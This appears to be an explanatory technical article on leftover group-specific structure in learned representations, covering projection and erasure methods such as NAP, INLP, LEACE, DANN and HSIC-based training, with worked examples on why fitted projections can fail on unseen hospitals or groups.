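# Leftover group-specific structure in learned representations and failure on unseen groups

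## What is group-specific structure, and what does it mean to hold a group out?

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy on data from a source they were not trained on. A tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals tends to do worse at a fourth, and a brain-signal decoder trained on thirty people tends to do worse on a new person. The source can also be a language or the population that a text is about. *Group* is the general word for such a known source, though much of the literature says domain or environment instead.

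One explanation for the loss involves how the model represents its inputs. Modern models turn each input into a long list of numbers, which carry traces of where the input came from as well as what it shows. These traces are group-specific structure. Engineers can try to delete them with a projection, a linear operation fitted on the training groups. If the projection misses some of this structure, what remains might shift data from a new group to where the classifier gives wrong answers. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for all of them.

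### Five hospitals, one task

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains 455,954 small image patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, collected at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. A standard network scored 93.2% on fresh patches from its training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital outside the training set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) still reports a drop, from 96.6% on fresh patches from the three training hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

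*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists the reasons the hospitals differ: how the laboratory preserves the tissue, which stain it uses and for how long, how it calibrates the scanner, and which patients it treats. Some of the differences are visible to the naked eye. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches of the same tissue class side by side, and one hospital's are markedly more purple than another's.

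### Representation, direction, probe, projection

A model of this kind has two parts, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls the featurizer and the classifier. The featurizer turns a patch into a vector h, its *representation* (also called an embedding, or features). The classifier turns h into an answer. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared eight pretrained image models on tissue patches, with representations of between 512 and 2,560 entries.

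A *direction* is a unit vector v in that space, and the dot product v·h gives a patch's position along it. The simplest way to find a tumour direction is to subtract the average normal patch from the average tumour patch. A *probe* is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, trained on the representations while the featurizer stays fixed. Koyun trained tumour probes at one hospital and tested them at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five hospitals. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the hospital, and its accuracy then measures how much hospital information a linear rule can recover.

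A *subspace* is the set of all points reachable by combining some chosen directions, as two directions span a plane. The projections discussed here remove the part of the representation that lies in such a subspace. For a single direction v, this means replacing h with h − (v·h)v, which sets every patch's position along v to zero and leaves its position along every direction perpendicular to v unchanged. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions to remove.

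### The additive model

A simple model makes the argument precise. For a patch from hospital g, write

h = μ + y·s + b_g + ε

Here μ is the overall mean across the training hospitals, y is +1 for tumour and −1 for normal, s is the label signal, b_g is the *group offset*, and ε is everything else that varies from patch to patch. The group offset is a hospital's mean representation minus μ. The offsets of the training hospitals span the *group subspace*.

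Suppose that, on the classifier's scale, tumour patches average +1 and normal patches −1, with the cut-off at zero. Patches from a new hospital are more purple, and this offset adds 1.5 to their scores. The hospital's tumour patches then average 2.5 and its normal patches 0.5, so the classifier labels most of the normal tissue as tumour, even though the two classes are as far apart as before. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) makes the general point that a shift common to a whole group leaves all differences between its members unchanged. An offset at right angles to the direction the classifier uses does no harm, however large, because it adds nothing to the score.

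Defining a hospital's offset by its mean can mislead, because the mean depends on the hospital's mix of classes as well as on its stain. If a share p of its patches contain tumour, the mean includes a term (2p − 1)s. Two hospitals with identical equipment, one with 80% tumour patches and the other with 20%, would differ by 1.2s, and a projection that removed this difference would delete the tumour signal. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* makes the same point about the observed mean of new data, which can mix nuisance with meaning. The usual remedy is to balance the classes first. Koyun sampled equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, and split the data by patch rather than by slide to keep that balance within each hospital's training, validation and test sets. Splitting by slide would have left tumour prevalence ranging from 0.1% to 83% across the sets.

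*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) tested whether real representations add up this neatly. It approximated image embeddings from two widely used vision models as a sum of one vector per factor of the image. The part that the sum failed to explain was spread thinly over many directions, with no dominant one. This is encouraging for additive models, but the three image sets had known, controlled factors that did not include stain or scanner.

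### When the label signal itself differs

The additive model assumes that tumour changes the representation in the same way everywhere. It may not. Giving each hospital its own deviation d_g in the label signal yields

h = μ + y·(s + d_g) + b_g + ε

The term d_g is *class-dependent group structure*, which we can find by measuring the shift separately for each class. In the notation above, tumour patches move by b_g + d_g and normal patches by b_g − d_g. Half the sum of the two shifts is therefore the offset, b_g, and half their difference is the change in the label signal, d_g. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) bases its error bound on such shifts, defined as the displacement of each class mean between the old data and the new.

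Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, analyse a simplified version of this case for directions that represent concepts in language models. Their theoretical model has no offset. Each group's signal is v* + γv_g, where v* is a *shared direction*, v_g is a deviation at right angles to it, and γ is greater than 1, so the group's own part outweighs the shared part. They also assume that some weighted sum of the deviations, with weights summing to one, equals zero.

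With only two groups, that requirement forces the deviations to point in opposite directions, so the dot product of the two signals is 1 − γ², which is negative. A classifier that used the first group's direction would be wrong more often than right in the second, even though some direction works in both. These assumptions were chosen to make a proof work, and hospitals may not satisfy them. They do show that a classifier can fail on a new group even when every group offset is zero.

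### Three things "residual structure" can mean

If someone fits a projection on the training hospitals and applies it, a report that "group structure remains" could refer to any of three findings.

Leftover group-specific structure could mean that a new probe, trained on the projected representations, can still predict the training hospital better than chance. This is the easiest kind to measure because it needs no new data. Embeddings can also contain a lot of hospital information before projection. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) could tell five medical centres apart from unprojected embeddings with up to 99.3% accuracy. But the probe only tests hospitals whose data were available when the projection was fitted.

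An unseen hospital may still be displaced after the projection, even when the training hospitals have become indistinguishable. The part of its offset that survives the projection is the *leftover offset*. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals share a scanner, while the other two each use a different one. We can't learn the effect of changing scanners by comparing the first three.

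The unseen hospital could instead encode the label along a different direction, and moving its data back to the training mean would not repair that. At least for a linear classifier, an offset adds the same amount to every score in the new hospital, which leaves the ranking of its patches from least to most suspicious unchanged and makes only the cut-off wrong, whereas a changed label direction can damage the ranking.

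### Testing on a group left out

*Leave-one-group-out testing* is the standard way to estimate performance on a new group. With five hospitals, a researcher trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test group once. Each time, the researcher must use only the four training hospitals to fit any projection and to choose every setting, such as the number of directions to delete. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept choosing settings on the test group as valid benchmarking. One alternative they describe is to run a second leave-one-out loop within the training groups.

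A common shortcut is to pool all the data and split it at random. Patches from every hospital then appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can score well by recognising the hospital. Howard and colleagues measured how much this raises scores on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large archive with slides from many hospitals. They trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features, once with ordinary cross-validation and once with each hospital confined to a single fold. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the area under the ROC curve (a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that had looked predictable, 20 no longer were. The score for genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is about chance. Scores for features that pathologists can see in tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly barely changed.

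That pattern makes sense if the network had been using hospital identity as a proxy for the label. Ancestry varies a lot between hospitals' catchment areas, so a network that recognises a hospital's stain can guess a patient's ancestry. The link between group and label is even closer in diagnostic studies of brain recordings, where each person has one fixed label, so identifying the person is enough to predict the diagnosis. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for electrical brain recordings, cites accuracies above 95% on pooled random splits that drop to around 60% on unseen people.

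Running more random splits does not help estimate performance on unseen groups. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that repetition only gives a more stable answer to the wrong question. They also count 600 recording segments from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. By that standard, a five-hospital dataset has only five independent units for claims about new hospitals, so a leave-one-hospital-out average over it is very uncertain.

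The gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals also doesn't cleanly measure the harm from the shift, because the new hospital's patches may be harder to classify. Koh and colleagues' accuracies of 93.2% and 70.3% for the tissue patches come from different hospitals, so some of the 23-point gap could reflect a difference in difficulty. They recommend comparing two models on the *same* test group, one trained with some of that group's data and one without.

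### What does not count as a new group

Koh and colleagues describe both training and test data as weighted mixtures of groups. If the test groups all appear in training and only their weights change, the shift is a *changed mixture*. For example, a detector might be trained mostly on hospital A and a little on hospital B, then used mostly at B. The data used to fit a projection on both hospitals includes both offsets. An unseen group has no weight in training. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) proves an error bound for new groups that lie close to a blend of the training groups, but hospitals with a new scanner may well lie further out.

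*Adaptation*, by contrast, allows the use of data from the new group, often without labels, before testing. A few hundred unlabelled patches from the new hospital are enough to estimate its mean and subtract it, which removes the offset (subject to the class-mix trap above). Good results from adaptation are useful in practice, but they are not evidence that a projection learned on other hospitals would have worked on the new one without this data.

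Holding a group out is harder with a pretrained model, because the featurizer's pretraining data may include the group even if the probe's training set doesn't. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of contamination: copies of the test images in the pretraining data, and different images in the same style. It attributes success on drawings and other renditions by CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, largely to the second kind. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) made CLIP unlearn some styles so that the test groups would be closer to unseen.

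Data collected after training can still come from a group the model has already seen. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested forecasting models only on observations published after the models' release. The pretrained models still gained most on Wikipedia page views, the source that supplied the bulk of one model family's pretraining data. Similarly, next year's slides from a training hospital would still belong to a group used in training. Strictly, a *held-out group* is one from which no data was used for training, fitting the projection or choosing settings. For large pretrained models, that is often impossible to confirm.

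### A chain of three claims

With these distinctions in place, the explanation at the start becomes a chain:

1. Group structure remains in the representation after the projection.
2. That structure displaces the new group.
3. The displacement causes the errors.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A probe may still separate the training hospitals after projection, yet a new hospital with the same stain and scanner as one of them may be close to the training mean. A new hospital may also be far from that mean along directions that the classifier ignores, so the size of a displacement alone does not predict how much the error increases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) shows something similar for linear causal models. As additive shifts become large, the error of some candidate predictors stays the same while the error of others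 becomes large.

Inferring that a model uses information because a probe can find it is just as unsafe. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) disabled components of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's output. For toxicity, the probe's score collapsed but none of the outputs changed, while for truthfulness a quarter of the outputs changed.

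A hospital can be displaced and have a high error rate without the displacement causing the errors, which could instead come from a different label direction or from harder images. Showing that the displacement is responsible requires removing the leftover offset, changing nothing else, and checking whether the errors go away.

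## How is group structure projected out?

The simplest way to find group directions is to compare examples that share a label but come from different groups. Any remaining average difference between them must come from the group. Speech researchers used this idea to build *nuisance attribute projection* (NAP) for systems that check whether two recordings have the same speaker. These systems have to ignore differences in microphone and language, which change how they represent a voice.

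### Nuisance attribute projection

Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, used NAP to remove language from voice representations with 256 entries. The method takes four steps:

1. For each speaker with recordings in at least two languages, average the representations within each language.
2. For each pair of languages, subtract one average from the other and scale the difference to length one.
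3. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences, and make its top k eigenvectors (the k directions along which the differences vary most) the columns of a matrix V.
4. Replace every representation h with Ph, where P = I − VVᵀ.

For tissue patches, the class replaces the speaker. Within a class, differences between hospitals reflect changes in both the label signal and the offset, so NAP picks up both. The shared signal s cancels in these differences, so a hospital with unusually many tumours doesn't distort the estimate.

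With two groups, if every difference is A minus B, an ordinary covariance calculation starts by subtracting the average difference, which is the offset we want to delete. Including B minus A as well avoids this problem.

The offsets of G training groups span at most G − 1 directions. Measured offsets also contain noise, because each group average comes from a limited number of recordings. The eigenvalues therefore don't drop sharply to zero, and the researcher has to choose k, the number of directions to remove. If k is too small, some group structure remains, and if it is too large, the projection also removes information that distinguishes speakers.

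Hosseini-Kivanani tried eleven values of k between 1 and 50. The equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, fell from 2.70% without NAP to 2.18% at k = 30, then rose slightly at k = 50. With 40 languages in the data, the additive model would allow up to 39 directions, so 30 is unsurprising. But the same development recordings were used to estimate the subspace and choose k, so 2.18% is a poor guide to the error on a held-out group. NAP also helped on unseen languages, but by a smaller proportion.

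NAP gives a fairly weak guarantee that no other k directions capture more of the variation in the differences than the k it removes. A probe may still recover the group, because a small offset that contributes little to the covariance can identify a hospital reliably if patches vary little in that direction.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Probes are good at finding small but reliable differences. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a method called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the group, then deletes the directions of the probe's weights from the representation, which makes that probe useless. Another probe may still succeed using other directions, so INLP trains a new one on the projected data, deletes its directions too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the largest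 group. Each round's directions are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the combined result is a single projection. With two groups, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP could remove gender from GloVe, a set of word representations. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

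*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes gender information with Mean Projection, which deletes one direction, the difference between the group means. This protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it disturbed the similarities between words less. The result suggests that gender did not really occupy 35 directions.

A small example shows why INLP needs so many rounds. Suppose two groups differ by 1 on each of two uncorrelated measurements, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The best linear probe weights the second measurement 100 times as heavily as the first because its variance is 100 times smaller. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removes almost only the second measurement, and the groups still differ by about one standard deviation on what is left. Deleting the difference in means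 removes the whole gap in one step.

### LEACE

In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues introduced *least-squares concept erasure* and proved that three conditions are equivalent: every group has the same mean representation, the cross-covariance between representation and group label is zero, and no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss. Equal group means are therefore the right target. An edit that meets these conditions on the data used to fit it is called a *linear erasure*.

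To apply LEACE to G hospitals, mark each patch's hospital with a list of G numbers, a one for its own hospital and zeros elsewhere. The cross-covariance between representations and these lists is a matrix with one column per hospital. The column for hospital g works out as p_g·b_g, the hospital's share of the patches times its group offset. LEACE then proceeds as follows:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations. This step, called *whitening*, gives every direction a variance of one and removes all correlations.
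2. Delete the directions that the whitened columns span.
3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

In one line, r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ), where P here is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened columns. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

Projection deletes at most G − 1 directions, so at most four for five hospitals. The sum of p_g·b_g over all hospitals is zero because the offsets are measured from the overall mean, so the last offset can be computed from the others. For a grammatical attribute with 18 values, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360.

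Whitening lets LEACE make the group means equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Mean Projection makes the means equal without whitening, but can change the representations more. With two groups, LEACE moves every example parallel to the difference in means, by an amount that depends on how strongly the best linear probe would assign it to one group. In the two-measurement example, with groups of equal size, the average squared distance moved is about 0.5, compared with about 1.0 for Mean Projection.

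The guarantee covers only linear probes. If one hospital's patches are split evenly between +1 and −1 along some direction while another hospital's are all at 0, the means are equal and a linear probe fails, but a rule based on distance from zero separates the hospitals perfectly. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in recordings of electrical brain activity. They treated each person as a group and applied LEACE to three pretrained models on four datasets. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the person fell to chance in all twelve combinations, but a nonlinear probe could still recover identity in one of the models, REVE.

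The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained on that data must score at chance by construction, so the check provides no evidence about anything else. On fresh data from the same groups, a small difference in means returns because LEACE estimated the original means from a sample. They show that the squared difference, after whitening, grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples, so using a hundred times more patches makes it about a hundred times smaller. More patches from the training hospitals don't help remove a held-out hospital's offset, because that offset was never part of the cross-covariance.

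### When groups differ in their mix of labels

Equal group means are a reasonable target only when every group has the same mix of classes.

LEACE can create a group difference within each class, even if there was none before. In the previous section's example, tumour patches make up 80% of hospital A's data and 20% of hospital B's. Suppose that after LEACE, a classifier still scores tumour tissue 2 points higher than normal tissue on average within each hospital. A's overall average is then 1.6 above its normal-tissue average, while B's is 0.4 above its own. Since LEACE made the overall averages equal, A's normal tissue must score 1.2 lower than B's normal tissue, and A's tumour tissue 1.2 lower than B's tumour tissue. A tumour patch from A therefore outscores a normal patch from B by only 0.8 on average.

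He and colleagues prove that if a binary attribute and a binary label are associated, any representation with the same mean for both attribute values either loses its linear label signal or differs by attribute within at least one class. No choice of eraser avoids this conflict, and neither does making the representation fully independent of the attribute.

Ravfogel et al. had noticed a related gap in INLP, where gender could be unrecoverable across a whole set of biographies but still recoverable among the nurses. They therefore trained each round's probe within one randomly chosen class. He et al. instead use TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE that calculates the cross-covariance separately within each class and removes both results. With two groups and two classes, these are the same-class differences that NAP collects, so TC-LEACE is close to NAP with whitening and no need to choose k. It requires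 class labels only for fitting.

TC-LEACE was tested on 19,237 chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. The two are strongly linked, since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. TC-LEACE recovered most of the performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and within each diagnosis the tube remained about as hard to detect as after LEACE. This is a good reason to use class labels whenever the training groups have different mixes of classes. However, the overall group means stay unequal, so a probe that ignores the label will still detect group structure.

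### Penalties during training

All the methods so far edit representations from a trained model. The alternative is to train the featurizer so that group structure never becomes prominent.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for projecting out group structure, known as DANN. It adds a second classifier, which is trained to predict the group from the representation. A *gradient reversal layer* between the featurizer and this group classifier passes representations forward unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by a negative number, −λ, on the way back. The group classifier therefore learns to recognise groups, while the reversed signal trains the featurizer to make them harder to recognise.

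The justification is a bound on the error in a new, target group. Apart from terms for sample size, the target error is at most the training error, plus a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two groups apart, plus the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both groups. One estimates the second term by training a classifier to separate the groups and computing 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε, which gives 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. DANN reduces this term but does not directly control the third, which stays large if tumour changes the representation in opposite ways at the two hospitals.

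Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for adaptation, where unlabelled data from the target group is available in training. Researchers also use it with several training groups and no target data, but then the bound does not cover a group that the group classifier was not trained on.

Group information can also remain in a representation when a group classifier performs at chance. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a freshly trained classifier of the same architecture recovered information that adversarial training had apparently removed. In *Disentangled speaker and nuisance attribute embedding for robust speaker verification*, Kang, Mun and colleagues (2020) describe adversarial training as unstable and sensitive to its settings. When Hosseini-Kivanani added an adversarial language classifier to the speaker system, performance became more even across language conditions, but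 the equal error rate on the development data rose from 2.97% to 4.39%.

Instead of training an adversary, one can penalise a measured difference between groups. *Deep CORAL* (2016) uses covariances. Its loss, in the form that *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives, is

‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the two groups, d is the number of dimensions and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. Means don't appear in it. If a second hospital's patches are an exact copy of the first's, shifted by 1.5, the loss is zero and the whole group offset remains. For this reason the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested on unseen groups matches means as well. Even then, differences beyond means and covariances can survive, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges for the original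 method.

The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) has no such ceiling. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain it as an extension of the cross-covariance. Instead of looking for correlations between the representation and the group label themselves, HSIC looks for correlations between smooth functions of each. For n examples, the estimate is

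HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the similarity between every pair of representations, L contains the similarity between every pair of group labels, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts averages. The result is large when patches with similar representations tend to come from the same hospital.

If similarity is the dot product, HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance, which is zero exactly when LEACE's condition holds. With a Gaussian similarity, which decreases smoothly with distance, the true HSIC is zero only if representation and group are completely independent. But training reduces an estimate of HSIC from a limited sample, which cannot prove complete independence.

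*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) had already used similarities of this kind to build a projection for unseen groups. Its method, *domain-invariant component analysis*, finds directions along which the training groups' distributions differ little, while preserving the relation between input and label. The method needs no data from the new group, but its theory treats the training groups as random draws from a larger population of groups that includes the new one. That assumption is hard to check with five hospitals. A later method, invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), finds stable directions from the class means.

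### Nonlinear erasure

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, is meant to remove information about an unwanted attribute that a neural network could read from a finished representation. It trains a sequence of small networks, each of which reduces the HSIC with the attribute a little further while keeping the HSIC with the label high. Akbari and colleagues explain that mapping the representations into the space of smooth functions behind HSIC and applying a linear erasure there is not enough, because this blocks linear probes in that space but a nonlinear probe may still work.

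*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also uses a projection but chooses it differently. Its method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and makes the groups' whole distributions as alike as possible. It measures the difference with *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares average similarity within groups to average similarity between them. Minimizing this discrepancy doesn't explicitly force the means to match, so the stronger version of LEOPARD applies a LEACE projection first.

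They tested it on about 400,000 short biographies, trying to hide each person's gender while keeping their profession (one of 28) predictable. The representations come from the language model BERT, and both accuracies below come from neural networks.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
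| Chance level | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE has to delete only one dimension to hide a two-valued attribute from linear probes. Hiding it almost completely from a neural network required deleting more than 600, which lowered accuracy on profession by over 14 percentage points. Cutting the remaining dimensions from 150 to 50 hid the attribute only slightly better and lowered accuracy by another 11 points. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, because many professions have a skewed gender balance and the conflict between groups and labels applies here too. Saillenfest and Lemberger recommend no single best r. The choice is even harder for a new hospital, since none of these numbers measures performance on an unseen group.

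Linear projection is a crude way to remove group structure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaces it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns h into a new representation, and the decoder reconstructs h from that representation and the group label. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an HSIC penalty on dependence between the new representation and the group. The encoder can drop group information because the decoder receives it separately.

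Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is fully independent of the group, it contains everything about the input except the group. Actual training may not reach this ideal. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the group, which is false if tumour patches make up 80% of one hospital's data and 20% of another's. In their simulations, small violations of this assumption did little damage.

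### Storing group structure separately

Simai and colleagues' decoder needs the group label because the group information has to be kept somewhere. Other methods keep it in a separate part of the model.

*Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis et al., 2016) trains one shared encoder and a private encoder for each group. A decoder reconstructs the input from the shared and private parts together. One penalty discourages overlap between the two parts, and another penalizes differences between the shared parts of different groups. The classifier receives only the shared part. Like DANN, the method was designed for adaptation.

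Kang and colleagues applied a similar idea to speech. Their network produces two vectors for each recording, one meant to identify the speaker and the other the device or emotional state. Without using an adversary, training rewards each vector for doing its own task and for being uninformative about the other task. On recordings from six handheld devices and on emotional speech, this method made fewer errors than gradient reversal.

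Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020), in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*, split the classifier instead of the representation. Each training group g has its own weights,

w_g = w_c + W_s γ_g

where w_c is common to all groups, the few columns of W_s are directions for group-specific adjustments, and γ_g sets how much of each adjustment group g uses. The method keeps w_c perpendicular to W_s, and after training it discards everything except w_c. CARE, the method of Karlekar and colleagues, makes a similar split for concept directions in language models, but keeps the group-specific part for use when the group is known.

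For a linear classifier, deleting directions from the representation gives the same scores as removing them from the classifier's weights, because an orthogonal projection P satisfies w·(Ph) = (Pw)·h. If separate storage keeps a perpendicular w_c and discards W_s, it therefore has the same effect as a projection that deletes the columns of W_s. The two approaches differ in how they find those directions and in what they can do for the training groups. If tumour looks slightly different at hospital A, a model with a stored adjustment for A can use that difference to classify A's patches, whereas a projection may have removed it. A held-out hospital has no stored adjustment, so predictions for it depend only on the shared part.

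## Why can a projection that works on the training groups miss a new one?

A projection can only delete directions that can be found from the training groups, and K groups provide at most K − 1 offset directions, the same limit that applies to LEACE. With two hospitals, the only such direction is the line between their means. Deleting it makes the two means equal but leaves any other directions in which hospitals can differ.

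### How much of a new group's offset survives

Suppose that hospitals can differ along r directions, and that their offsets vary equally in all of them. The training hospitals then reveal a random (K − 1)-dimensional slice of this r-dimensional space. A new hospital's offset, δ, has on average a fraction (K − 1)/r of its squared length in that slice. The projection P removes this part, so the expected share that survives is

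(r − K + 1) / r

With r = 30, the projection leaves in place, on average, 70% of the squared length of a new group's offset when fitted on 10 training groups, 37% when fitted on 20 and none when fitted on 31. In each case it looks perfect on the training groups because their means all coincide after projection. Leaving 70% of the squared length means leaving about 84% of the length. If offsets follow a normal distribution, the share of squared length left for a single new group has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 10 training groups.

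Real offsets probably vary more in some directions than in others. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, worked out what happens in that case. They were studying how to compress large data tables, but the mathematics is the same. If offsets have variance λ_i along direction i, the share that survives in that direction is approximately

1 / (1 + γλ_i)

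where we choose γ so that the removed shares add up to K − 1. When all the variances are equal, this gives the simple formula again.

If offsets have a variance of 4 along 10 directions and 1 along another 20, then γ is 0.25 with 10 training groups. About half the squared offset remains along each strong direction and 80% along each weak one. Overall, 60% remains, compared with 70% when the variance is equal in all 30 directions. Dereziński and colleagues also show that if the variances decrease exponentially from one direction to the next, the expected leftover decreases exponentially as groups are added.

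An uneven spread of offsets helps on average, but the offsets that remain after projection are concentrated in directions along which training groups seldom differ. A hospital with unusual equipment may therefore benefit little. If one hospital in 20 uses a certain scanner, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen training hospitals use it. If none do, the projection is fitted without any data on that scanner's effect.

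Noise in the group means makes this problem worse. If two hospitals contribute 1,000 patches each, and representations have 1,000 entries with unit variance, the measured difference between the hospitals' means contains noise with an expected squared length of 2. If the true difference also has a squared length of 2, the measured direction is about 45 degrees off, and deleting it leaves half of the true squared difference. With 100,000 patches per hospital, only about 1% would remain.

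The formula depends on r, which nobody knows in advance. We can estimate it roughly by fitting the projection without one of the training groups and measuring how much of that group's squared offset remains. With five hospitals, a projection fitted on four should leave 25% of the fifth's squared offset if r = 4, and about 93% if r = 40. But this gives only five measurements, and they aren't independent because the fits share hospitals. They also can't reveal a kind of difference that none of the five hospitals has.

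### When a surviving offset does harm

The leftover part, like any offset, matters only to the extent that it moves the scores. For a linear classifier with weights w, the scores move by w·Pδ, which is zero whenever w has no component along the surviving directions.

Suppose again that tumour patches score +1 on average and normal patches −1, with the cut-off at zero and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With equal numbers of each, the classifier is right 84% of the time. If a leftover offset raises every score by 1, tumour patches average 2 and the classifier gets 98% of them right, but normal patches average 0 and it gets only half of them right. Overall accuracy drops to 74%. A shift of 0.5 would lower accuracy by only 3 percentage points, while a shift of 2 would lower it by 26.

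A randomly chosen tumour patch still scores higher than a randomly chosen normal patch 92% of the time, as it did before the shift, so moving the cut-off by the size of the shift would restore the lost accuracy.

In a representation with many dimensions, a leftover offset can be long and still barely change scores. If w has length 1 and points in a direction unrelated to the offset, an offset of length 5 in 1,000 dimensions typically changes scores by about 0.16, which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

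However, w may be related to the offset. The training groups all have the same mean along the surviving directions, so the classifier can't learn from their data that those directions are unreliable. If one of those directions also helps predict the label, training will put weight on it.

### When the label signal changes

This is more dangerous when groups differ in how they encode the label. For example, a representation might have three features, all with unit variance. The first is *invariant*, meaning it relates to the label y (+1 for tumour, −1 for normal) in the same way in every group. The other two are group-specific. The table shows each feature's mean given y.

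| Group | Invariant feature | First group-specific feature | Second group-specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group A | y | 2y | y |
| Training group B | y | −2y | y |
| New group | y | any value | −y |

With equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, A and B both have an overall mean of zero, so plain LEACE would delete nothing. A projection fitted within each class, such as NAP, detects a difference only in the first group-specific feature, where tumour patches average 2 in A and −2 in B. It deletes that feature and keeps the second, which behaves the same way in both groups.

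The best linear classifier on what remains adds the two surviving features. Its score averages 2y with a standard deviation of √2, so it is right 92% of the time in both training groups. In the new group the two features' means cancel, so the average score is zero for both classes and accuracy is 50%. Unlike in the offset example, moving the cut-off can't help, because the scores no longer rank tumour above normal. If the second group-specific feature had a mean of −2y there, accuracy would be about 24%.

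The projection does not cause this failure. It removes the first group-specific feature, which was already harmless, and leaves the one that matters. A linear classifier trained on equal amounts of data from A and B would give the first feature no weight anyway, because its relation to the label reverses between the two groups. The classifier would therefore score the same 92% and 50% without the projection.

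If we add a third training group, C, whose group-specific features have means of 0 and −y, the three groups' means on these features within the tumour class are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, −1). The means differ along both features, so the projection deletes both. The classifier then has to rely on the invariant feature, and it is right 84% of the time in every group, including the new one.

Groups A and B each lose 8 percentage points because the second group-specific feature was informative there, but the projection is protected against groups in which that feature misleads. It also now improves on ordinary training. A standard linear discriminant fitted to all three groups would still put some weight on the second group-specific feature, because it agrees with the label in two of the three, and would score about 79% on the new group.

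### How many groups does it take?

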